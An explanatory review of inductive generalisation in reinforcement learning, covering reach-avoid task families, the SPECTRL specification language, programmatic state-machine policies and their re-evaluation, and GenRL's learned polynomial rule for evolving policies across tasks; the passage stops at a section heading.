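# Inductive generalisation in reinforcement learning: training on related tasks and testing on unseen ones

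## Task families, policies and success on unseen tasks

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trying actions, receiving a score for what follows, and adjusting. Inductive generalisation is a narrower problem in which the agent trains on a few members of a numbered family of tasks, where one fixed change turns each task into the next. It then attempts unseen tasks from the same family without further training, which researchers call zero-shot. Most of the experiments use small simulated machines, such as a car on a plane, a robot arm with two joints, or a drone.

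The usual model for such problems is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, and a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state after a given action in a given state. For a car on a flat plane, for example, the state is a pair of coordinates (x, y). In the version that Subramanian, Roy and Bansal (2026) simulate in *Decoupled Behavioral Cloning for Scalable Inductive Generalization in RL from Specifications*, the action is a forward speed and a heading. The agent does not have the transition rule. It can only act and observe where the car ends up, normally in a simulator. *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (2021) makes this assumption explicit, and the later work on task families shares it.

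A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action from what it observes. Here it is usually a small neural network. The car's policy, for example, takes the coordinates as input, outputs the steering, and has one hidden layer of eight units. A rollout is one run of a policy from a starting state to the end of an attempt. Two rollouts of the same policy can differ because the car may start from a slightly different spot and transitions may be random.

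Reward is a number that the agent receives at each step. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard objective, which is to find the policy whose total reward over a rollout is highest on average. For the car, an obvious reward is minus the straight-line distance to the goal. If there is a wall on the plane, this reward includes no penalty for driving through it, so a designer has to add one and decide how large it should be relative to distance.

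### A base task and an update

Most tasks in this field are reach-avoid tasks, in which an agent must reach a goal region without entering an unsafe region. Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal (2026), in *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, write such a task as a triple (G, η, Xᵤ), where G is the set of goal states, η the distribution of starting states and Xᵤ the set of unsafe states. A rollout succeeds if at some step T the agent is in G and has not been in Xᵤ at any step up to T. They assume that an agent that enters an unsafe state never leaves it, which is reasonable for collisions.

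An inductive task family then needs three ingredients:

- a base task T₀ = (G₀, η₀, Xᵤ);
- a function update_goal, which turns one goal region into the next;
- a function update_init, which turns one starting distribution into the next.

Task i + 1 is (update_goal(Gᵢ), update_init(ηᵢ), Xᵤ). The unsafe states stay the same throughout, and applying the two functions over and over produces as many tasks as anyone wants. The name comes from the shape of the definition, a base case and a step, as in a proof by induction. (Other authors use the word differently. For Nyberg and Johnson (2025), in *Vejde*, an inductive policy is a single policy that copes with a whole class of problems of varying size.)

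The car family comes from *Inductive Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Specifications* (Subramanian, Roy and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a method called GenRL. Suppose that in task 0 the car starts near x = 0 and has to reach a goal further up the plane, with a rectangular obstacle in the way. The update from each task to the next moves the start half a unit to the right and leaves the goal in place, so task i starts near x = 0.5i. The paper also has a version in which only the goal moves, by half a unit, and another in which the start and goal move together.

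The paper writes the new starting distribution as η(s + (0.5, 0)) and describes the result as a shift to the right. Read literally, the formula shifts the start to the left, since the new density at x = −0.5 equals the old density at x = 0. An implementation needs a minus sign to shift the start to the right. Subramanian, Kushwah and colleagues (2025), in the conference version of *Inductive Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Specifications*, keep the formula and describe the shift as leftward in one sentence and rightward in another, though their car moves right.

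A family can look less regular than this and still fit the definition. In the same work, a robot arm moves a tower of eight blocks to a new pile, one block per task. In task 0 the arm goes from height 8 of the source pile to position 0 of the target pile, then back to height 7 for the next block. In task 3 it goes from height 5 to position 3 and back to height 4. Each update lowers the source pile by one block and raises the target pile by one. The joint angles change far less evenly because the position of the arm's tip depends on their sines and cosines, so the arm needs a different movement for every block.

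In three of GenRL's task families, the update changes the physics. For example, a pole on a cart grows by 0.4 units with each task, or a pendulum gains 0.1 units of mass. The formal definition allows only changes to the goals and the starting states, so these families fit it only loosely.

Subramanian and colleagues hypothesise that if the tasks in such a family follow from one another by a regular step, good policies for them may too, which is what makes these families interesting. Researchers have tried to exploit this regularity with small state-machine programs that repeat a behaviour as often as a task requires, and with a learned policy-evolution rule that turns the policy for one task into the policy for the next.

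### Writing the task down: SPECTRL

Reward functions are an awkward way to specify tasks with several parts. Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani (2020), in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, give the example of a robot that must reach a point q, then a point p, while avoiding an obstacle and keeping some fuel in the tank. A single number has to balance all these requirements. The robot also needs to record whether it has reached q, because the right action at the same position can differ before and after. If reward arrives only at the end, the agent may never receive any, so designers add partial rewards by hand, and their choice of these rewards affects whether learning works.

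Their alternative, SPECTRL, is a small language for writing specifications, which are formal statements of what a rollout must achieve and avoid. A program compiles the specification into a reward that includes partial credit, and adds the memory that the task requires. Specifications are built from predicates, which are yes-or-no tests on a single state. For the car, reach(g) is true when the car is within a small distance of the point g, and avoid(O) is true when the car is outside the rectangle O. Four constructs combine predicates into specifications.

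| Construct | A rollout satisfies it when | Example for the car |
|---|---|---|
| achieve b | b is true at some step | achieve reach(g) |
| φ ensuring b | the rollout satisfies φ, and b is true at every step | achieve reach(g) ensuring avoid(O) |
| φ₁ ; φ₂ | an earlier part of the rollout satisfies φ₁ and the rest satisfies φ₂ | achieve reach(g₁) ; achieve reach(g₂) |
| φ₁ or φ₂ | the rollout satisfies at least one of the two | achieve reach(g₁) or achieve reach(g₂) |

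The second row is the reach-avoid task again, but the SPECTRL specification requires the car to avoid the obstacle for the whole rollout, while the triple (G, η, Xᵤ) requires this only until the car reaches the goal. If the rollout continues past that point, a car that reaches the goal and then backs into the obstacle satisfies the triple but fails the SPECTRL specification.

SPECTRL borrows from temporal logic, the logic of statements such as "eventually" and "always". In *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications*, a 2026 doctoral paper, Subramanian warns that SPECTRL formulas are not ordinary temporal logic and remarks that the approach could in principle work with other formalisms. The approach requires all tasks in a family to share a formula template. The update changes only what the predicates refer to, so reach(g) becomes reach(g + (0.5, 0)) when the goal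 moves. Longer formulas can be split into reach-avoid tasks, one for each stage of the task, which is why so much of the research treats the reach-avoid task as its basic unit.

With a specification in hand, success has a precise meaning. The probability that a policy π satisfies a specification φ is

Pr[π ⊨ φ] = the expected share of rollouts of π that satisfy φ,

where the average runs over starting states and over whatever randomness the transitions contain. Nobody can compute this exactly without the transition rule, so experimenters estimate it. Subramanian and colleagues run each policy 1,000 times on each task and count the successes, and the task counts as solved if the share clears a success threshold. In training, the aim is to make this probability as high as possible on the training tasks taken together. The quantity of real interest is the same probability on the unseen tasks,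 and training never measures it.

### Three settings for a test

How much a test reveals depends on how the test tasks relate to the training tasks. Kirk and colleagues distinguish three settings.

For much of the history of deep reinforcement learning, researchers tested an agent on the same task it had trained on, as in most work on Atari games and standard simulated robots. A high score on that task is weak evidence of more general ability, because such policies often fail on slightly altered versions of the same environment, and sometimes when only the random seed changes.

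A more demanding test uses new tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks. The usual example is Procgen, a set of video games with computer-generated levels. The agent trains on 200 levels drawn at random and then plays levels from the full range, so its training levels are a fair sample of the test levels, much as in an ordinary test of an image classifier.

The hardest setting tests a policy on tasks from a different distribution than the training tasks. For example, a robot may train in simulated rooms and then have to work in a real one. Adding more simulated rooms does not make the real room a sample from the training distribution.

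Inductive families belong with the last setting, though they are a milder case of it. Experimenters choose the task numbers by hand, and the training and unseen numbers never overlap, so the training tasks are not a random sample of the family. But any two tasks differ only by a single number and a known update, which is much more structure than a robot has when it moves from simulation to the real world.

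### Between the training tasks and beyond them

Within a numbered family, interpolation means testing on tasks that lie between the training tasks, and extrapolation means testing on tasks beyond them. If the car trains on tasks 0, 5 and 10, testing on task 7 is interpolation and testing on task 11 is extrapolation. Kirk and colleagues expect interpolation along an ordered factor like this one to be easier. They also expect extrapolation to go better when the training tasks cover a wider range, even if the test tasks still lie outside it.

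The main studies of inductive families differ in whether they test extrapolation or interpolation. GenRL tests extrapolation. In its car experiments, training uses six tasks, and testing then steps upward through the task numbers that training left out. In the tower experiments, the arm trains on the top four blocks and is tested on the bottom four. Subramanian and colleagues, in the 2026 paper on behavioural cloning, instead require the training set to include both the first and last tasks, typically with training tasks at regular intervals in between. Every unseen task therefore lies between two training tasks, which makes the test one of interpolation. As a result, the number of unseen tasks solved measures something different in the two papers. In the later design, that number also cannot exceed the number of tasks between the first and last that training left out, whereas it has no upper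 limit in a family that continues indefinitely.

### Why tasks 0 to 5 do not settle task 6

Suppose the car has trained on tasks 0 to 5 and solves all of them. Their starting points run from about x = 0 to x = 2.5. The same policy may still fail on task 6, which starts only half a unit further on, near x = 3.

Training gives no such assurance. It adjusts the network's weights until the actions are good in the states that training rollouts visit, and it places no direct constraint on the actions anywhere else. Many different settings of the weights steer well from every start up to 2.5 but produce different actions at 3. Which one the agent learns depends on the shape of the network, the random initial weights and the order of its experience, none of which has anything to do with task 6. Kirk and colleagues argue that standard methods give no grounds for expecting the right behaviour on values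 that training never covered. They think success is possible, but only with some added assumption about how the tasks vary. An inductive family supplies a candidate for that assumption, but whether it holds has to be tested.

When only the start changes between tasks and the goal stays fixed, one policy could in principle solve the whole family by driving to the goal from wherever the car is. When the goal changes too, a policy whose only input is the car's position may not be able to solve every task, because the same position may require heading left in task 2 and right in task 5. The policy then needs the task number as an extra input, or each task needs its own policy.

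In their 2026 cloning experiments, Subramanian and colleagues trained a single network, for comparison, to imitate policies that already worked on the individual training tasks, with no rule connecting one task to the next. It learned a fair number of the training tasks, about a quarter as many as their own method did. Across all the benchmarks, it solved none of the unseen tasks, all of which lay between training tasks. So although interpolation is easier than extrapolation, an agent can still fail at it completely.

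The correct policy can change abruptly within a family even when the tasks change gradually. In one of GenRL's families, the car must pass through one of two waypoints before it reaches the goal, and its start moves one unit to the right with each task. The better route runs through the left waypoint for tasks 0 to 4 and through the right one from task 5 onward. Even if an agent learned tasks 0 to 4 perfectly, training on them alone would give it no experience of the route that task 5 requires.

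## One program for every task

One way to rule out policies that fit the training tasks but fail on the next one is to allow only policies that handle a harder task by repeating the same behaviour more times. Inala, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize*, did this with short programs that repeat a behaviour until some condition holds. They defined inductive generalisation as the ability to handle instances of a task that need any number of repetitions.

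Their formal definition is looser than that. It has one distribution of starting states for training and another for testing, and the test distribution includes extreme states that never occur in training. A physical quantity, such as the width of a parking space, distinguishes the tasks instead of a number, and there is no update from one task to the next. The definition doesn't include repetition either, so that has to come from the policy.

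### Leaving a tight parking space

Their main example is a car parked between two stationary cars that must reach the next lane without hitting either one. The state is (x, y, θ, d), where x and y give the car's position, θ its orientation and d the distance between the other two cars. The policy sets a velocity and a steering angle. When d is large, the car can simply drive out. When d is small, it has to go forward and back several times, turning a little more on each leg.

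A state-machine policy suits this kind of manoeuvre. It has a few modes, each with an action rule, which sets the action while the mode is active, and switching conditions, which determine when another mode takes over. The active mode is the policy's only memory. The machine that Inala and colleagues' algorithm learned for the car has three working modes.

| Mode | Velocity, steering | Switches when |
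|---|---|---|
| 1: forward and left | 2.4, 0.35 | front gap ≤ 0.31: go to mode 2; x ≤ −1.13: go to mode 3 |
| 2: backward and right | −2.0, −0.09 | rear gap ≤ 0.33: go to mode 1 |
| 3: forward and right | 1.6, −0.35 | θ ≤ 1.58: stop |

The car starts in mode 1 and drives forward until it is close to the car in front, then reverses in mode 2 until it is close to the car behind. It alternates between the two until it has moved far enough sideways (x ≤ −1.13). Mode 3 then straightens it in the new lane. If two conditions hold at once, the machine follows the one that holds by the larger margin.

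Nothing in the table depends on d or on a count of the legs driven so far. In a narrower space each leg is shorter and the machine switches between modes 1 and 2 more often, but the same ten numbers still work. Each leg ends about 0.3 metres from a neighbouring car, so the machine has no room to move in a space with less than roughly 0.64 metres of slack. Because the program is readable, a person can lower that limit by hand. Inala and colleagues lowered both gap thresholds to 0.1 and raised the steering angle in mode 1 to its maximum of 0.5, an edit with no obvious counterpart in a neural network.

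### Learning the machine: a teacher that adapts

A state machine is hard to train. Gradient methods can adjust its velocities and thresholds, which are continuous, but the choice of which observation triggers which switch is discrete. Inala and colleagues tried making the discrete choices continuous too and optimising the whole machine directly, on ten parallel threads for up to two hours. The policies did poorly even on the training tasks, because a machine with so few parameters has many local optima, settings that no small change improves.

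Other researchers get round this by training a neural network first and fitting a program to its behaviour. *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning without Oracles* points out that networks and programs can represent quite different policies, so the program often performs much worse than the network it imitates. Inala and colleagues address this with adaptive teaching, which changes the examples to suit the program that has to imitate them.

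The method alternates between two procedures, which they call the teacher and the student. The teacher here is an optimiser that computes a plan for each of several sampled starting states, so it is not a policy at all. The student is the state machine. Both improve a lower bound on one objective, the log of the average of exp(λR(τ)) over rollouts τ. The reward R is zero for a rollout that reaches the goal safely and negative otherwise, and λ sets how much reward counts against ease of imitation (they used 100 throughout). In each round the two procedures solve

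teacher: τₖ = arg max over τ of λR(τ) + log p(τ | π, xₖ), for each starting state xₖ

student: π = arg max over π of Σₖ log p(τₖ | π, xₖ),

where p(τ | π, x) is the probability that the current machine π produces the rollout τ from x. During training the machine's numbers are the centres of bell curves rather than fixed values, so this probability is defined.

The teacher's plan is a sequence of actions with a duration for each, such as driving forward and left for a set time, then backward and right for another. It has no conditions or loops, so it works from only one starting state. To let gradients adjust the durations, the method gives every stage of the plan the same number of time steps and varies the length of the steps. The second term in the teacher's formula is too hard to compute exactly, so the teacher samples rollouts from the current machine, keeps the ten with the best combination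 of probability and reward, and searches for a high-reward plan close to those.

The student then has to combine several plans into one machine, but the plans don't specify which mode each stage belongs to. Trying every assignment is impractical because ten plans of ten stages each and four modes give 4¹⁰⁰ possibilities. Expectation maximisation, a standard method for data with hidden labels, avoids this by alternating two steps. First it estimates how likely each stage is to belong to each mode. In one of the paper's illustrations, a stage belongs to one mode with probability 0.65 and to another with probability 0.35. Then it resets each mode's action to the average of the stages' actions, weighted by those probabilities. For the switching conditions, the algorithm tries each observation with "at most" and "at least", and fits the threshold so that the condition becomes true when the plan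 changed stage and not before.

In the next round the teacher plans again, this time favouring plans close to what the machine already does. Several ways of leaving a parking space may earn a car the same reward, and this preference selects those that a machine with three or four modes can reproduce. In a worked example with two starting states, the teacher's plans earned the full reward of 0 in both rounds. The student's rewards were −0.30 and −0.36 after the first round, and −0.15 and −0.04 after the second, so the plans had become easier to imitate without getting worse. The car needed two rounds, and a quadcopter flying an obstacle course needed 13.

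The teacher needs a known model of the environment because its optimiser adjusts a plan by simulating the equations of motion and computing how the final reward changes with each action and duration. The finished machine acts on observations alone and needs no model. Inala and colleagues also assume that the motion has no randomness. Where no model exists, they suggest learning one from data, and they leave a model-free teacher to future work.

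### Eight benchmarks

They tested how well the method extrapolates on eight control problems, each with a test range outside the training range. The main comparison measures performance as the share of 1,000 rollouts that stay safe and reach the goal. The principal baseline is a neural network trained for ten million steps with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that needs no model of the environment. Another baseline is a version with an LSTM, a network with memory. They trained each method five times and kept the run that did best on the training range.

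| Benchmark | Training range | Test range | How the PPO network did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car (space between parked cars) | 12 to 13.5 m | 11 to 12 m | trained well, transferred poorly |
| Quadcopter (course length) | 40 m | 80 m | trained well, transferred poorly |
| Quadcopter, obstacles not observed | 60 m | 120 m | did not train well |
| Cart-pole (duration; pole length) | 5 s; 0.5 | 300 s; 1.0 | trained well, transferred poorly |
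| Pendulum (mass) | 1 to 1.5 kg | 1.5 to 5 kg | transferred, slower to the goal |
| Swimmer (segment length) | 1 | 0.75 | transferred, slower to the goal |
| Acrobot, a two-link pendulum (masses) | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 2 | transferred |
| Mountain car (engine power) | 0.0005 to 0.0015 | 0.0003 to 0.0005 | transferred, faster to the goal |

The state machines succeeded on every test rollout in four of the first six problems. On the other two, both quadcopter courses, some rollouts collided, but only near the end of the course. Inala and colleagues show these six comparisons in a bar chart without printed values, so each gap can only be estimated.

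The network also transferred on half of the benchmarks. On the swimmer, both policies succeeded, but the state machine covered ten units in about 35 seconds and the network took about 45. On the mountain car, where an underpowered car rocks back and forth to climb a hill, the state machine took about a third longer than the network in the test range. Both tasks involve repetition, so repetition alone does not prevent a network from generalising. The paper emphasises cases where the network performs well in training but fails outside the training range, which happened on the car, the fully observed quadcopter and the cart-pole. The LSTM, which unlike the feed-forward network has memory, often failed to learn even the training range.

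In another experiment on the car, Inala and colleagues kept the test range at 11 to 12 metres and widened the training range in steps, from a fixed 13 metres to the whole interval from 11 to 13. The state machine did well on the test range for many of the training ranges. The network's test score rose at first, then fell because its training score fell. The last training range contained the whole test range, so the network's weakness there was a failure to learn narrow spaces rather than a failure to extrapolate.

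### Other routes to a program

Later researchers have looked for programs without a teacher or a model. Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, objected that state machines scale badly because the number of possible switches between modes grows with the square of the number of modes. Inala and colleagues accept a similar limit, and none of their machines has more than four modes. Trivedi and colleagues' system, LEAPS, writes programs with loops and if-statements for Karel, a grid world in which an agent moves, turns and handles markers. It first learns from 35,000 random programs to represent each program as a list of numbers, placing programs that behave similarly close together. It then searches that space for a program that earns a high reward on the given task.

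*Synthesizing Programmatic Policy for Generalization within Task Domain*, by Wu, Shen and colleagues, uses recurrent networks as the conditions in if-then-else programs, training on tasks with few objects and testing on tasks with more. In the Tower of Hanoi, a policy trained on one to four discs took 151 steps on seven discs, against 250 for an ordinary network trained on the same tasks in the same way. The program without its recurrent part took 258, so the if-then-else structure alone did not help on this puzzle. It helped a lot in stacking plates, where the network needed an average of 235 steps for eight plates, the program without recurrence 73 and the full version 61. Because these are step counts rather than success rates, they are not comparable with Inala and colleagues' figures.

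More recent methods use language models for the discrete part of the search. In *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025), a language model proposes the structure of a controller and a numerical search sets its constants. Adaptive teaching was built to handle the same split between discrete and continuous choices. The method in *Code to Control* (2026) found a controller for the video game Pong after seven calls to a language model and 25,312 steps in the game, while the strongest PPO baseline used 20 million steps.

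### The neural policies, retrained

Whether a program generalises better than a network depends on how well the network was trained. In *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL* (2025, revised 2026), Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues went back to the experiments behind the claim that programs generalise better. OOD stands for out-of-distribution, meaning that the test tasks fall outside the training range. The paper covers TORCS (a car-racing simulator), Karel, and the parking problem of Inala and colleagues.

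Earlier researchers had trained programs and networks on one TORCS track and tested them on others, where the networks crashed. Rajabpour and colleagues lowered one weight in the reward from 1.0 to 0.5 so that the car drove more slowly. They trained 30 networks on one track, and 13 learned to complete laps. Of those 13, 76% also completed laps on one unseen track and 69% on another. On a harder training track, only 4 of 15 networks learned to complete laps, but all four also completed laps on both of its test tracks. With the original reward, all three networks crashed on every test track.

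Networks trained with the new reward drove the training track more slowly, and only about a third of the 30 training runs produced a network that drove the first unseen track. The programs transferred in all three of their runs. Networks can therefore generalise on TORCS, but the programs did so more reliably. Rajabpour and colleagues suspect that the programs succeed partly because they are worse at maximising reward, and conjecture that programs better optimised for speed on the training track would also crash on other tracks.

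In Karel, Rajabpour and colleagues changed the network's input. Trivedi and colleagues had trained networks on 8×8 or 12×12 grids, and these networks failed on 100×100 grids. One of them received the whole grid and another, an LSTM, received only the neighbouring cells. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a plain network the neighbouring cells and its own last action, which matters because an agent halfway along a staircase may see the same cells whether it is going up or down. This network generalised to the 100×100 grids and did better than LEAPS. With so little input, it can learn a rule such as "follow the right-hand wall", which works on a grid of any size, and it cannot pick up accidental patterns from distant cells.

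Parking was the difficult case. For the 2025 version, Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 state machines by Inala and colleagues' method and 15 networks with DQN, which learns the value of each action and had worked better than PPO in preliminary trials. They tested each policy from 100 starting states in the training range and 100 in the test range.

| | State machines (30) | Networks (15) |
|---|---|---|
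| Solved all 100 training starts | 6% of policies | 40% of policies |
| Solved all 100 test starts | 6% of policies | none |
| Average success, training starts | 26% | 86% |
| Average success, test starts | 16% | 18% |

The 6% comes from two machines, which solved every start in both ranges. Six networks solved the whole training range, but none of them solved the whole test range. For this task, a perfect training score was a good sign that a state machine would generalise, but it didn't guarantee that a network would. On average, though, state machines and networks did about equally badly in the test range, and most of the state machines failed to learn the task at all. Inala and colleagues' perfect score for the car may not reflect a typical run, because they kept the best of five. If two runs in thirty succeed, a batch of five contains a successful one about 29% of the time.

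The 2026 version, *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, goes further and reports that networks can match or exceed the programs on all three benchmarks, including parking, when trained with sparser observations and rewards that encourage more caution. Rajabpour and colleagues now explain the results with two conditions. The space of possible policies must contain one that generalises, and the learning method must be able to find it. They argue that on these benchmarks both programs and networks met the first condition, but the networks' original training did not meet the second.

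The parking machine's only memory is which leg the car is on, and the last action shows this because a negative velocity means the car is reversing. A policy that receives its last action as an input therefore needs no memory of its own. It also needs no loop, because the environment calls it at every step. The network in Inala and colleagues' experiment already received the previous step's observations as an extra input, from which it could in principle compute the direction of travel. A lack of memory is therefore unlikely to explain its failure.

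### Tasks that should still favour programs

Rajabpour and colleagues expect a real difference where a task needs a data structure that networks struggle to learn, such as a stack or a queue. Their example is a maze with corridors two cells wide. In the usual Karel maze, the agent always has a wall beside it and can follow it to the goal without remembering anything. In the wider maze, it must remember where it has been.

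They trained on 20×20 mazes and tested on 100×100 ones. They used FunSearch to find the program: a language model proposes programs and an evaluator scores them. After 21 rounds it produced breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm that explores a maze outward from the start with a queue. This solved every maze at both sizes. PPO with a recurrent network averaged a return of 0.09 on the small mazes and 0.11 on the large ones, where 1 means reaching the goal.

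This evidence is weaker than it appears. The network never learned the small mazes, so the test doesn't show how a competent network would transfer. The program also observes more than the network. It reads the full map of walls and the position of the goal, whereas Rajabpour and colleagues set the problem for an agent that senses only the cells around it. Some of the gap may come from that extra information, which is the kind of confound they found in earlier comparisons.

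Work on language models offers some independent support. Tong et al. (2026), in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, tested models on shortest-path problems and found that they transferred well to unseen maps but consistently failed when the paths became longer. Giving the models more computation when answering did not fix this. Tasks that need any number of repetitions also vary in length, so a policy that does well on new mazes the size of its training mazes may still fail on a bigger one.

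### Policy class and baseline

The state machine's advantage is smaller than the 2020 results suggest, but the 2025 parking results still show part of it. Restricting the policy to a few modes made training success a better predictor of test success. Average success fell by 10 percentage points from training to test for the state machines and by 68 for the networks. Good policies were still hard to find, and most runs of adaptive teaching failed on the parking task even with a known model of the car.

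The neural baselines' results depended on the training set-up as much as on the network. A slower car or a smaller field of view was enough to reverse published failures, which casts doubt on other comparisons of the same form. For instance, *COvolve* (2026) reports that standard algorithms, including PPO, had success rates near zero on its harder grid environments even though the networks observed everything. But in Karel, observing everything was part of what kept networks from generalising.

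Neither study tests a family in which the movement itself has to change from task to task, as it does when a robot arm moves a tower. A program with a fixed set of modes can repeat much less of its movement in such a family. Later studies use Inala and colleagues' method as a baseline for policy-evolution rules, which let the policy change with the task.

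## A learned rule that turns one task's policy into the next

GenRL, which Subramanian and colleagues described in a 2024 preprint and published in 2025, computes each task's policy from the previous task's policy. A program with fixed modes instead uses the same policy for every task in a family. GenRL learns the computation from a few training tasks, then repeats it to get policies for tasks it has never attempted.

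The method rests on the hypothesis that when the tasks in a family change in a regular way, good policies for them do too. The group has stated this with varying confidence. In a 2023 workshop abstract, Subramanian and colleagues called such families "repeated tasks" and wrote that their policies "should also be inductive". In the later preprint, they changed "should" to "may" and gave an example of a family where the hypothesis fails. Their wording is strongest in their 2026 paper on behavioural cloning, where they write that such tasks "must have inductively related policies", though they discuss the same kind of exception.

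### A polynomial in the weights

A neural policy is a list of numbers, its weights and biases. A policy-evolution rule therefore has to turn one list of numbers into another list of the same length. Searching among all functions of that kind is hopeless, so GenRL considers only polynomials:

[πᵢ₊₁] = κₘ ⊙ [πᵢ]ᵐ + … + κ₁ ⊙ [πᵢ] + κ₀

Here [πᵢ] is the list of weights for task i, and each κ is a list of the same length. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry, and the powers apply in the same way. The κs, called template coefficients, stay the same at every step, so applying the rule i times to the policy for task 0 gives the policy for task i. Subramanian and colleagues call this unrolling.

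The main experiments all use degree one. Each weight w then follows its own recurrence, wᵢ₊₁ = κ₁wᵢ + κ₀, which has a closed form:

wᵢ = κ₁ⁱw₀ + κ₀(κ₁ⁱ − 1)/(κ₁ − 1) if κ₁ ≠ 1

wᵢ = w₀ + iκ₀ if κ₁ = 1

When κ₁ = 1, the weight changes by equal steps from one task to the next. When κ₁ is between 0 and 1, the steps shrink and the weight approaches κ₀/(1 − κ₁). When κ₁ is above 1, the steps grow. The number of coefficients does not depend on the number of tasks. For example, a network with two inputs, eight hidden units and two outputs has 42 weights and biases, so its degree-one rule has 84 coefficients.

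For example, the robot arm that moves a tower of blocks has two links, each 10 units long in most versions of the task, and its policy sets two joint angles. Suppose the tower stands 10 units from the arm's base and each block is one unit high. To reach height y, the arm needs an elbow angle of arccos((y² − 100)/200). Suppose also that a single weight sets this angle directly, although in a real policy it depends on the whole network. The table compares the angle the arm needs with the angles from two rules, both chosen to fit tasks 0 to 3.

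| Task | Height | Angle needed | w → 0.87w + 17.5 | w → w + 3.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 100.4° | 100.4° | 100.4° |
| 1 | 7 | 104.8° | 104.8° | 104.3° |
| 2 | 6 | 108.7° | 108.7° | 108.2° |
| 3 | 5 | 112.0° | 112.1° | 112.1° |
| 4 | 4 | 114.8° | 115.0° | 116.0° |
| 5 | 3 | 117.1° | 117.6° | 119.9° |
| 6 | 2 | 118.7° | 119.8° | 123.8° |
| 7 | 1 | 119.7° | 121.7° | 127.7° |

On tasks 0 to 3, both rules are within about half a degree of the right angle. By task 7, the rule that only adds a constant is off by 8 degrees, which moves the tip of the arm about 1.4 units, more than the height of a block. The linear rule is off by 2 degrees, or about 0.35 units, and would probably still touch the right block. But its predictions approach 134.6°, while the arm never needs more than 120° at this distance. The linear rule would therefore also fail in a longer family, and its fit to tasks 0 to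 3 doesn't show when.

Subramanian and colleagues justify the polynomial form in the published version by noting that polynomials can approximate any function. That argument does not cover this polynomial, because each weight's next value depends only on its own current value, whatever the degree. For example, suppose a car at position x on a line moves at speed wx + b, and its goal in task i is at 2 + 0.5i. The policies with w = −1 and b = 2, 2.5, 3 solve the first three tasks, and the rule for b adds 0.5 each time. The policies with w = −1, −0.8, −0.64 and b = 2, 2, 1.92 also solve them, approaching the goal more gently each time. No function of b alone can produce the second sequence of b values, since it would have to map 2 to both 2 and 1.92. GenRL can still succeed on such a family because it needs only one sequence of good policies that the rule can express. It fits the rule to rewards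 rather than to separately trained policies for tasks 1 and 2, so it does not have to reproduce a sequence the rule cannot express.

### One rule for each stage

GenRL splits each task into subtasks instead of looking for a single rule that covers the whole task. It first turns the SPECTRL specification into a graph, using a construction from *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications*. Each vertex is a region the agent may have to visit, and each edge is a reach-avoid task that leads from one region to another. In the branching car family, the car passes through one of two waypoints on its way to the goal, so the graph has four vertices (start, g₁, g₂ and goal) and four edges. All tasks in a family have the same graph because they share a formula template, and only the positions of the regions differ.

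Working edge by edge makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy. The best policy for the whole branching task changes abruptly where the better route switches, but the policy for driving from the start to g₁ does not, since the start moves only one unit further right from one task to the next.

The algorithm finishes every edge into a vertex before it trains the edges out of it. For each outgoing edge, it trains a base policy on task 0 by ordinary reinforcement learning, then searches for template coefficients that work across the training tasks. A training task in which the edge is impossible would distort the search, so GenRL drops that task from the edge's training set.

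It also keeps track of the best route to each vertex in each training task. If P(u, i) is the best success probability for reaching vertex u in task i, then

P(u, i) = max over edges w → u of P(w, i) × p(w → u, i),

where p(w → u, i) is the estimated success rate of the edge's policy in task i. Suppose the car reaches g₁ with probability 0.98 and goes on to the goal with probability 0.95, while the figures for the other route are 0.90 and 0.97. The products are 0.93 and 0.87, so the route through g₁ is best for that task. The states in which the best route's rollouts arrive at a vertex become the starting states for training the next edge. The policy for a later stage therefore practises from the positions in which the earlier stage leaves the car.

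### Searching for the coefficients

GenRL finds the coefficients by random search, a family of methods that change the parameters at random and keep the changes that help. *Hierarchical Policy Design for Sample-Efficient Learning of Robot Table Tennis Through Self-Play* (2018) gives the basic form of the update as

ĝ = (1/N) Σₖ (r(θ + δₖ) − r(θ − δₖ)) δₖ,

where θ is the list of parameters, each δₖ is a random change and r is the total reward of a rollout. If adding δₖ earns more than subtracting it, the parameters move towards δₖ. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) added three features and named the result Augmented Random Search, or ARS. It standardises the policy's inputs, uses only the changes that earned the most, and scales each step by the spread of the rewards. ARS found linear policies with high rewards on a set of simulated walking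 robots, though its results varied a lot between runs.

In GenRL, the parameters θ are the template coefficients. For each random change to θ, the algorithm builds one rule with the change added and one with it subtracted. It applies each rule repeatedly, starting from the base policy, to get a policy for every training task, then runs these policies and combines their rewards into one score per rule. In the preprint's settings, it tries 30 changes per update and uses the best 8. The reward is minus the distance between the agent and its goal. Subramanian and colleagues write that the reward depends on satisfying the edge's specification, but the formula they give has no term for obstacles.

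The combined score is a soft minimum, which gives most weight to the task with the lowest reward. The paper doesn't give the formula, but a common version averages the rewards with weights proportional to exp(−r). Suppose the reward is the negative distance to the goal, and one rule leaves the car 0.2, 0.3 and 4 units away in three training tasks, while another leaves it 0.8, 0.9 and 3 units away. The plain averages are −1.50 and −1.57, which favour the first rule, but the soft minimums are about −3.8 and −2.6, which favour the second. The soft minimum suits extrapolation because a rule that handles most of the training tasks but fails badly on the last one is a poor guide to later tasks.

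### Choosing a branch

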